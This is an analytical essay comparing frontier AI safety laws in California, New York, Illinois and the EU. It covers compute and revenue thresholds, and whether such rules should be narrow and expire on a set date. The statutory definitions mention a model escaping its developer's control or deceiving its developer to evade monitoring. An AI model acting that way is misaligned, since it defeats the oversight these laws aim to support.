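# The case for deliberately narrow, expiring rules on frontier AI

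## What frontier AI rules cover and how long they last

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and the companies that train them. California enacted the first such American law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed close copies. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of the same class of model since August 2025. All of these laws are difficult to draft because the models change within months, while a statute can stay in force for decades. The wording legislators choose now will determine which systems the law covers in 2030.

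Some people think rules on frontier AI should be narrow and temporary. They would write the law specifically for today's large language models (systems that learn mainly by predicting text) and have it expire after a few years, so that legislators have to write it again. Some of them fear that bad rules will stifle innovation, while others fear that weak rules will become outdated as the danger grows. Their opponents want either broad definitions that last or a law whose technical details an agency can update.

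### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act dates from December 19, 2025, and was substantially amended on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

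The main duty in that template is to publish a safety framework. A large developer must describe how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must then follow the framework. The company picks its own danger thresholds, as the states set no standard that models must meet. It faces a penalty if it breaks its framework, fails to publish it or misleads the public about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

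All three states define "catastrophic risk" the same way. California's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

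Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. These include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for the report, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allow 72 hours. If death or serious injury is imminent, all three give developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

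Illinois goes further than the other two on audits. From 2028, a large developer there must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in any state.

The European rules have two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's rough equivalent of frontier models, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

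### How the laws decide whom to cover

The state laws start with a very wide definition of an AI model and narrow it in steps. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, or arithmetic steps on a computer, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large" one.

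Two hypothetical companies show how the tests interact. A startup with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model and must report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no obligations under these laws.

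The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, while the revenue test is an entity-based trigger because it depends on the company rather than the features of any one model. New York originally used compute to define both the models and the large developers its law covered. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

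Europe uses compute as a proxy for capability. Under the classification rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The American state laws, by contrast, don't cover a model that stays below their compute threshold, however dangerous it turns out to be.

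These definitions follow the way companies build language models today less closely than one might expect. The foundation-model test in the state laws mentions neither text nor neural networks, and a quite different kind of system could meet it. The EU definition, which the European Commission quotes in a question-and-answer page, includes training by "self-supervision at scale" as an example rather than a condition, because the words "including where" come before the phrase. Self-supervision means that a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, without human labels.

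The EU statute's preamble and the European Commission's guidelines are more specific. Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, cites a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) under which models trained this way count as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the criteria in the guidelines are more than 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria describe the products of the mid-2020s rather well, but the Commission can rewrite its guidelines without going back to the legislators.

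| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California | None in Article 51 |
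| Wording tied to training | "trained on a broad data set" | Same as California | Same as California | "self-supervision at scale", as an example |
| Expiry date | None | None | None | None |
| Review | Yearly advice on definitions, first due by January 1, 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 2029 | Full evaluation by August 2, 2029, then every four years |
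| Who can change the threshold | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Publisher of the text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | European Commission |

### Ways to end, delay or update a law

None of the four laws has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or part of it on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it (called reauthorization). Sunset clauses are fairly common in other laws. The Illinois act that contains the AI rules also reprints a list of exemptions from the state's public-records law, and the exemption for data from automated license plate readers becomes inoperative on July 1, 2028. Rules can also end after a specified event instead of on a set date. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, provides that its frontier-model rules would cease to apply once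 the federal government adopted overlapping ones.

A sunrise clause delays a law until stated conditions are met. SB 53 has one for its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute. That section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission proposed a larger sunrise clause for the EU's AI Act, under which some obligations would start only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council recently rejected that condition and chose fixed dates.

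A review clause requires somebody to assess the law by a deadline, but the law stays in force whatever they find. California's clause is the most specific of the four. Every year the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature may ignore the advice. The European Commission's *Article 112*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, requires an evaluation of the whole EU Act by August 2029, with a proposal for amendments "where appropriate".

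A delegated update lets an agency change a threshold or definition under powers granted by statute. The European Commission has this power over the Act's compute thresholds, and the Commission's *Scope and objectives* calls the Act "easy and quick to adapt" partly because of the Act's delegated powers. According to the Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission must consult national experts and then notify Parliament and the Council. Either can block the change within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Either can also revoke the power. The delegated powers don't cover the Act's basic definition of a general-purpose model, so only the legislators can change that definition.

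That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. This is almost a sunset clause, except that the power continues if legislators do nothing. Much of the dispute over expiring AI laws is about whether it is safer for a rule to lapse or continue when a legislature is busy or deadlocked.

New York's new office has less discretion. It may write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold. In a voluntary federal scheme, by contrast, an executive order leaves the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

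A state law without an expiry clause can also end if federal law preempts, or displaces, it. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. For incident reports, SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but the office must withdraw that acceptance if the rule no longer qualifies. If such a federal rule expired, the state reporting duty would still be in place.

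### Precision and duration are separate choices

People often argue about narrow, temporary rules as though the two adjectives came as a pair. A legislature can choose either without the other.

| | Expires unless renewed | Lasts until repealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Illinois's records exemption for license-plate-reader data, which ends in July 2028 | California's duties for models above 10^26 operations |
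| **Broad** | An invented law making developers report any AI system that causes mass casualties, for five years | The EU's power to designate general-purpose models by capability or impact |

A technology-specific rule defines its scope by a named technique or technical feature, such as a quantity of training compute, while a technology-neutral rule defines it by function, effect or risk, whatever the technique. A rule can be exact without being technology-specific. A $500 million revenue threshold, for example, is exact but doesn't depend on how a company builds AI. The state laws mix the two approaches, using a technical threshold to determine what they cover and a mostly technology-neutral list of harms. They are therefore only partly an example of the narrow drafting that advocates propose, and because they never expire, they don't test the proposal that rules should expire.

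Narrow scope and expiry dates still tend to go together because the more closely a definition fits today's models, the sooner it is likely to become outdated. An expiry date is one way to force a revision. Delegated updates and an annual review that legislators take seriously are others.

### Lapses and coverage gaps

Each choice can leave dangerous systems unregulated in a different way. In a lapse, a law has expired and nothing has replaced it, so no one is covered. In a coverage gap, the law is still in force, but a new kind of system falls outside its definitions. For example, if a company matched the best current models with a tenth of the training compute, its new model might never reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. If the company had no other frontier model, it would then owe no reports under those laws.

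A lapse in the rules is easier to notice than a gap in their coverage. A lapse begins on a date set in the statute and frees every company at once. A coverage gap has no announced start and may free only one or two developers, and regulators may not notice it because a company outside the definition has no duty to tell them anything. California's legislators knew SB 53 left room for such a gap. They wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed.

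Advocates of expiring rules accept some risk that the rules will lapse in exchange for shorter gaps in coverage. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often lapses and gaps occur and how much damage happens during them.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case for precise, expiring rules, in a form that fits both its innovation and its safety versions, runs as follows.

1. Nobody can say with confidence how developers will build advanced AI in a few years, or which of its risks will matter most. The prevailing method, or paradigm, of large neural networks pretrained on text and other data may give way to another.
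2. For the models that exist now, a precise rule works better than a broad one. Companies can tell whether it applies, regulators can enforce it, and it burdens fewer bystanders.
3. Precise definitions age badly. Left alone, they come to cover systems that need no regulation, or to miss systems that do.
4. Without a deadline, legislatures rarely go back to repair a law in time.
5. An expiry date makes them go back, and the law they then write is better, because they know more.
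6. The harm from any lapse along the way is small, or careful drafting can prevent it.
7. If a new paradigm arrives between renewals, legislators can extend the law to it before the coverage gap does serious damage.

From these it follows that legislators should write frontier AI law precisely for present models and let it expire.

The enacted laws already bear on a few of these premises. California's instructions to its Department of Technology favor tests that are simple and that outsiders can verify, which puts premise 2 into law. On premise 3, Crowell & Moring report a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York's amendment is a weak counterexample to premise 4. The legislature rewrote the act without an expiry date forcing it to, but it did so within months of signing, before the law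 had taken effect, so the rewrite is little evidence of whether legislators will revisit the law in 2031.

A reader who accepts only some of the premises can reach a different conclusion. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 4 but doubts that expiry improves laws has good reason to prefer precise thresholds that an agency keeps current, as in Europe. Someone who doubts premise 2 but believes in deadlines should want a broad law that expires. A reader could also agree with everything up to premise 5 and still reject the conclusion, reasoning that one lapse at the wrong moment could do more harm than years under an outdated definition.

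## The innovation case: temporary rules keep mistakes from becoming permanent

Many people who want AI laws to expire fear over-regulation. They expect legislators to make mistakes with a technology this new, and they know that a bad statute can stay in force for years after people notice its flaws. An expiry date would at least limit the damage.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They would rely on existing law wherever it is adequate and make any new statute temporary. Gregory Dickinson is a law professor at the University of Nebraska, and Kevin Frazier works on AI policy at the University of Texas law school. Each has also written about this alone, and their separate pieces disagree more than one would expect.

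### How little legislators know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a central planner needs is scattered among millions of people, much of it in forms nobody could write down. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to AI. A legislator drafting rules for self-driving cars could in principle find out how well the sensors work, but not how much risk each passenger would accept for a faster trip. Even factual questions can stay open for a long time. Dickinson points out that people have studied alcohol for at least a century and still don't know whether moderate drinking is good or bad for them. Legislators who write detailed AI rules today are guessing, and Dickinson argues that their errors become law.

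Hayek's point is strong against rules that trade off one group's preferences against another's, and most of Dickinson's examples are of that kind: state laws on deepfakes, manipulative app designs and data sharing. It is weaker against a duty to tell a state office that a model has escaped its developer's control. A legislature doesn't need to know people's preferences to want that report, although it may still misjudge which models to cover.

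Roger Cochetti, a former technology executive, argues in The Hill's *The inherent paradox of AI regulation* (2024) that AI rules should expire every few years, so that nobody has to choose between permanent rules and none. He points to American car regulators, for whom a big question in 1915 was how cars would mix with horses and buggies. They could not have written sensible rules for parking lots or passing lanes then, and by 1930 the number of cars in the country had grown from 2 million to about 23 million.

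### Why mistakes last

After a statute takes effect, companies hire compliance staff, pay for audits and change their products. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because these arrangements gain supporters who resist repeal.

Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives an example from trucking. American regulations require long-haul drivers to put out warning triangles when they stop by the road, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do it. Regulators have not yet approved the obvious substitute, warning lights on the truck itself, and some unions want to keep the rule as it is.

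The triangle rule shows that an outdated rule can survive even when everyone can see what is wrong with it, but it is a weaker argument for expiry. Most trucks still have drivers, so if the whole rule had lapsed, ordinary stopped trucks would have become harder to see. The rule needed an amendment. It is also an agency regulation, so the example counts against expecting agencies to keep AI rules current.

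Large companies may want to keep a burdensome rule because it burdens their rivals more. Frazier reports that Fortune 500 companies spent around $16 million each to comply with Europe's data-protection regulation, while medium-sized businesses spent $3 million, a far greater share of their budgets. Dickinson adds that big technology companies can also shape the rules. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and used some language from lobbyists and industry insiders. SB 53 is less open to the complaint that rules burden smaller companies more, since its heavier duties fall only on large developers.

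Legislatures sometimes correct their mistakes without a deadline. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that the EU passed an amendment postponing its duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027. Colorado delayed its algorithmic discrimination law until June 30, 2026. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, calls Colorado's law a cautionary tale because lawmakers had to scramble to fix their mistakes, but it also shows that they could revisit a law without an expiry date forcing them to. Both delays, like New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act, came before companies had to comply. They are therefore little evidence of how easily legislatures can change rules that companies have followed for ten years, which are the rules Dickinson and Frazier think are hard to remove.

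### How one state's rule becomes national

California once set a flammability standard for furniture fabric. Companies that want to sell in California often make one product for all their customers. According to Dickinson and Frazier, the standard became, in effect, the national one, and manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health people understood only later.

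In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) argues that AI worsens the problem of one state's laws affecting people in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must raise pigs if their meat is sold in the state. Farmers could, at least in theory, keep a separate herd for California. An AI company can't train a separate frontier model for each state, because a single training run may cost billions of dollars. If California changed how companies train their models, people in Ohio would use the changed models too.

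This is a serious argument against state rules on training, but SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. People in Ohio can read a framework that a company publishes for California, and publishing it doesn't change the model they use. The comparison with furniture fits a reporting law badly, though it would fit a law that told developers what to put in their models.

So far, states have influenced each other by copying laws as well as through the market. New York and Illinois adopted most of California's template, though *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states still disagreed on key definitions and on scope. Copying is a problem for advocates of expiry because if California's law lapsed, New York's and Illinois's would stay in force, mistakes included, unless they also had expiry dates.

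### What an expiry date would change

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that a temporary law is easier to manage than one that legislators have to repeal (quoted in Townhall, 2014). Critics need a majority to repeal an ordinary statute, whereas an expiring one lapses unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it. *Recipe for a Regulatory Spring Cleaning* (2024), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, proposed the same reversal for federal agencies, whose rules would expire unless the agencies justified keeping them.

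In *Issa's Plan to Hold Back the Flood of Internet Regulation*, a 2012 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer proposed that every new technology law expire 18 months to two years after enactment. He based the idea on Moore's law, the observation that the processing power of computers doubles roughly every 18 months. Legislators would also review all existing technology laws, repeal those they could not justify and put the same limit on the rest. Congress could renew a law as often as it liked, for up to two years at a time. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) instead urged Congress to pause AI regulation temporarily.

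Frazier, who has made the most detailed proposals for AI, calls sunset clauses "wildly underused". *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a worldwide survey of laws in the neighboring field of misinformation, found few sunset clauses outside measures adopted in response to COVID-19.

A sunset clause can end a law outright, which Frazier thinks suits emergencies, or let legislators extend it after a trial period. Someone then has to decide how long the trial lasts, what evidence will count, how large a majority renewal needs, and whether a renewed law becomes permanent or faces another trial. Frazier's draft federal statute, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, would for three years bar states from regulating AI development without a federal waiver. Any state law under a waiver would have to expire within 18 months of taking effect, which is about how long Frazier thinks a major advance in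 models takes.

Frazier pairs sunset clauses with sunrise clauses, which would hold a law back until someone could enforce it. Frazier's checklist in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* covers whether the agency has staff and money, whether lawmakers have consulted the companies, and whether the companies understand what compliance involves. Lack of readiness was a problem in California, where the privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules and a court then delayed their enforcement. If a law can't start until the agency has money, opponents can stop it by refusing the money, a risk Frazier does not dwell on.

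If legislators won't accept a sunset clause, Frazier would settle for regular reviews, and the evidence on those is mixed. Nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. The results evidently depend a lot on who is in charge. Expiry would force a vote, but it could not make legislators take the evidence seriously. Frazier concedes that sunset clauses have often fallen short of their promise.

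Dickinson and Frazier want supporters of a rule to prove that it reduces risk, but an expiry date only guarantees that supporters must win a vote. Advocates tend to treat these as the same burden. A useful law could lapse because the legislature was deadlocked, and a useless one could survive because auditors lobbied for it. In Reason's *What Government Can Learn From Moore's Law*, Veronique de Rugy welcomes the political effect of expiry, arguing that if every program had an expiry date, Washington's inertia would help advocates of limited government. That is a good reason to support expiry only if the goal is fewer rules rather than better ones.

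### Narrow statutes or general law

Some people who want temporary AI laws also want precise ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for covering only a few companies, for asking them to disclose instead of imposing technical standards, and for following national and international standards. It suggests the law could be a model for other states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, likewise endorses mandatory transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

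Even so, the Reason Foundation worries about the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the threshold. Dickinson and Frazier expect the opposite problem, that far more models will cross such thresholds than legislators intended, and both problems can occur at once.

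Dickinson and Frazier see this as a reason to distrust technology-specific statutes altogether. They call such statutes brittle and support expiry mainly to limit the harm when legislators insist on passing them. They also distrust some broad statutes, and argue that the neutral wording of the 1976 Copyright Act still carried the assumptions of its time. They prefer the common law, the body of principles that judges develop case by case.

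Their example is defamation. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about a real person, a court asks whether the company designed the system badly, or knew about the falsehood and kept publishing it, without having to decide whether a machine can be an author. When a self-driving car crashes, courts can ask about defective design, inadequate warnings and careless users, much as they would for any other car. Thierer has told Congress that product-defect, consumer protection and civil rights law already apply to AI too.

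Dickinson's 2026 article goes furthest. Its first recommendation is "Default to Generality", which it justifies by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because a driver can tell in advance whether 70 miles an hour is legal. A ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed is a standard, because a court works out what it means after the event. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply. By Dickinson's reasoning, a precise AI law that expires every two years takes a lot of work, because legislators have to write it again each time.

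When writing alone, Frazier often sounds like a member of a different camp. *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* says that applying old laws to new technology slows progress. In a Newsday essay, Frazier imagines a St. Louis startup whose model can spot pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. The product never leaves the lab because a technology-neutral state law requires a yearly outside bias audit of every "automated decision system" and there aren't enough auditors. Frazier's advice in the essay is to "Start narrow" and add an expiry date.

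The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate whom a law covers from what it requires. Frazier's imaginary statute is broad and rigid because it requires the same audit for every system. Dickinson's common law also covers everybody, but it requires only reasonable care, which can mean one thing for a toy and another for a cancer test. Neither would welcome a broad statute full of detailed duties, but they disagree about a narrow statute with modest duties, which roughly describes SB 53. Frazier commends its yearly review of definitions as a step in the right direction, while someone applying Dickinson's principles would first ask why California needed a special statute at all.

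The preference for common law also explains why this camp isn't very worried about AI statutes expiring. Courts can still hold companies liable for the harm they cause, and this camp thinks the common law handles most of that harm with or without a statute.

### Uncertainty and investment

Expiring rules can make it harder for businesses to plan. Frazier admits that a "hazy" sunset clause can leave companies unsure whether a law will last and how far to adjust their operations to it. Dickinson praises existing law because its predictability encourages investment, an argument in tension with a plan to put every AI statute up for renewal every two years.

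Frazier proposes writing the criteria for renewal into the law and having independent researchers, perhaps at university law schools, judge whether the law has met them. Companies could then follow the evidence and reasonably forecast whether the law will be renewed. This would help, but legislators could still ignore the evaluation, so companies would also have to forecast the politics.

Another reply is that permanent laws are uncertain too, as the postponements in Europe and Colorado show. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that within reasonable bounds it is useful because it leaves people room to turn abstract requirements into workable practice. But that argument is about uncertainty over what a rule means. Companies are more likely to put off the work if they don't know whether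 the rule will exist next year.

How much this matters depends on what the law requires. A company that has written a safety framework loses little if the duty to publish it ends, but an auditing firm that has trained fifty specialists could lose most of its business if audits are no longer required. Short expiry dates might therefore prolong the shortage of auditors in Frazier's cancer story.

Eighteen months also looks too short to produce much evidence for deciding whether to renew a law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so an 18-month limit would end it at the start of July 2027. California plans to publish its first summaries of incident reports in 2027, which would leave legislators six months at most to study them and vote. Illinois would have even less evidence, because its law starts in January 2027 but audits don't begin until 2028. The law would expire after six months of auditing,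 possibly before some developers had published a first audit.

### Remedies after the harm

Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, and Dickinson thinks they should. On this view, companies should be free to try new things, the law should respond to actual injuries, and judges will decide better once they know what went wrong. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

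AI can make fault hard to prove. Dickinson discusses a car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, where no one can say whether the code, the training data or a clash between subsystems was to blame. Courts have ways to deal with this. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Under res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the company then has to show that it took proper care.

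I expect these doctrines to work for car crashes and defective medical software, where there are many cases and the companies can usually pay. They look much weaker for the catastrophes the state laws are meant to prevent. A startup worth $100 million can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than the danger warrants.

Lawsuits also bring facts about failures to light only when someone has been injured and sues, which limits one of the benefits Dickinson and Frazier see in litigation. SB 53's duty to report a deceptive model can apply before anyone has been harmed.

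Dickinson and Frazier accept "targeted, temporary statutes" on top of the common law where AI creates truly novel, systemic risks. So the dispute is partly about whether AI has created such risks yet. Someone who thinks it has could accept most of their argument and still support a frontier AI law, provided the law was limited and had an end date.

### Which mistakes are irreversible

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argues in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* that waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. Economists call this option value. The group wants the government to enforce existing, technology-neutral laws while it gathers evidence, and to put sunset clauses in any future AI rules.

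Commercial spaceflight is the precedent for the innovation case. A 2004 federal law licensed private launches but barred regulators until 2023 from setting safety rules to protect the people on board, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers in writing and get their informed consent. The industry grew, and the International Center for Law & Economics credits the law with giving investors a stable environment and regulators years of flight data.

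The spaceflight precedent is a good one for risks that users knowingly take, but it doesn't carry over to risks imposed on other people. Throughout those years, the Federal Aviation Administration could still enforce safety standards that protected the general public. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would mostly be people who, like that public, never agreed to any risk.

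Option value can also be a reason to regulate early. If an unregulated model would do permanent harm, better information may come too late to prevent it. Frazier answers that over-regulation also does permanent harm. Patients die because nobody developed the treatment they needed, and a country with second-rate AI has weaker defenses against cyberattacks and other threats from its enemies. These losses are real even though no one can identify the victims. But legislators can repeal a law that delays a medicine, and the medicine usually arrives eventually, whereas they cannot undo a catastrophe.

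Expiry dates weaken the case for waiting to regulate, though people who support them to protect innovation seldom mention this. Suppose a reporting law costs companies $50 million a year and, over its first two years, reduces the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, an expected benefit of $200 million. After that, the models have changed and the law does nothing. The law is worth passing if it expires after two years, having cost $100 million, but not if it stays in force for 25 years and costs $1.25 billion. Anyone who trusts expiry dates to work should therefore be more willing to regulate early, because a mistaken rule would cost much less.

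## The safety case: precise rules now, with a forced return to the legislature

People who fear a catastrophe more than overregulation could also want a narrow, expiring law. They would expect the first frontier AI statute to be too weak, because legislators are writing it before the worst dangers are visible. It should therefore contain a few exact duties that regulators can enforce now, and expire on a fixed date so that a better-informed legislature has to replace it with something stronger.

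No prominent safety advocate appears to have defended this whole package. Anyone making the case for it has to combine arguments from people who support only parts of it: a law professor writing about wiretaps, lawyers who want agencies to keep the details current, and two senators whose bill would expire after seven years.

### Duties that hold up in court

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that this is enough. AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble. California's law has a similar weakness. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes its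 precautions in cursory, general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

A more exact statute could list the tests an auditor must run and the results the company must publish. A judge could then check the report against the list without having to decide what "best practices" were in 2028.

Vague wording is also risky when an agency has to defend its reading of a law in court. Bullock's example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have outside auditors assess a developer's precautions, but it doesn't make clear what happens if the precautions are inadequate. The agency in charge could try to settle that by regulation, but judges have recently been skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, so Bullock would much prefer a clear enforcement power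 in the statute.

This is a good argument for exact duties, but it doesn't show that a law should cover only language models. A statute could require every AI developer to report certain accidents within 15 days, which is exact and very broad. Bullock would also leave much of the detail to a federal agency, which would license auditors and set minimum requirements for audits. The agency's rules could be as precise as anything in a statute, and they wouldn't need to expire.

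### A small bill can pass sooner

In 2024 the British government was drafting a bill on frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, described a possible narrow first bill. It would cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems and build on voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had already made. The government would publish a timetable for further legislation alongside the bill.

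The paper supports a narrow bill and a planned return to the legislature, but the bill would have no expiry date, so the return would depend on a government keeping its promise. The paper also recommends leaving thresholds and other technical details to regulators. More than two years later, Britain still had no such act, so even a narrow bill may not pass quickly.

American states have had more success with modest bills. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws that mainly require disclosure. By contrast, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, see no realistic near-term chance of an international ban on frontier AI development. Congress struggles to pass anything, and by Winter and Bullock's count only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

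An expiry date might win a few more votes. Frazier, whose main concern is innovation, suggests in the JOLT Digest that legislators and the public may be more willing to support bold measures with a clear end date. Paul Ohm (2010) explains in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* that undecided members of Congress know they will get a second vote, and that opponents may fight less hard if they know they will have another chance to kill the law.

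That last reason should worry safety advocates. Opponents would accept the bill partly because they expect to defeat it later.

### Ohm's argument against neutral surveillance laws

Lawyers and legislators of all political persuasions treated technology-neutral drafting as a principle, but Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, thought it should be a choice. Defenders of neutrality usually argue that it treats similar technologies alike, and Ohm replies that some technologies ought to be treated differently. They also argue that neutral laws keep up with change, but Ohm says such laws also spread to things nobody considered. Their third argument is that Congress doesn't understand technology well enough to be specific. Ohm replies that neutral surveillance laws usually hand the decisions to an executive branch that may understand the technology no better.

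A 1994 wiretapping law shows how technology-neutral laws come to cover new technologies. It required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the government could tap with legal authority. Congress had mostly heard evidence about digital telephone switches, but it wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband internet and some internet calling services, which Congress had said little about when it passed the law. Privacy groups, libraries and universities objected, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge.

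A technology-specific law, by contrast, eventually fails to cover newer technology. In 1986 Congress regulated devices that recorded the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. That wording could be applied to cordless and mobile phones without an amendment, but it couldn't sensibly cover the addressing information in internet traffic, so the Justice Department had to ask Congress for new language. Congress refused the first few times, then agreed in 2001.

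Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and thinks it works better than a fixed expiry date. If the 1986 law had expired every four years, Congress would have had almost nothing to discuss in 1990. With a ten-year term, the first renewal, in 1996, would have come too early to deal with the internet, and the second, in 2006, too late. The law's wording brought the issue back at roughly the right time, about five years after Americans began going online in large numbers.

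Ohm's argument is the closest developed precedent for the safety case, but it supports only the call for precise rules. Ohm considers precise laws a better alternative to fixed expiry dates.

The 1986 example is also less encouraging than Ohm suggests. The September 11 attacks helped push the change through in 2001, so the good timing was partly an accident. Congress replaced "numbers dialed" with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", the kind of neutral phrase Ohm opposes, which gave legislators less reason to revisit the law.

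Other parts of the same 1986 act have had no such revision. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes parts of the statute as decades out of date, even though its drafters meant it to accommodate new technology. Without a deadline for revising it, an obviously outdated law can evidently stay in force for a long time.

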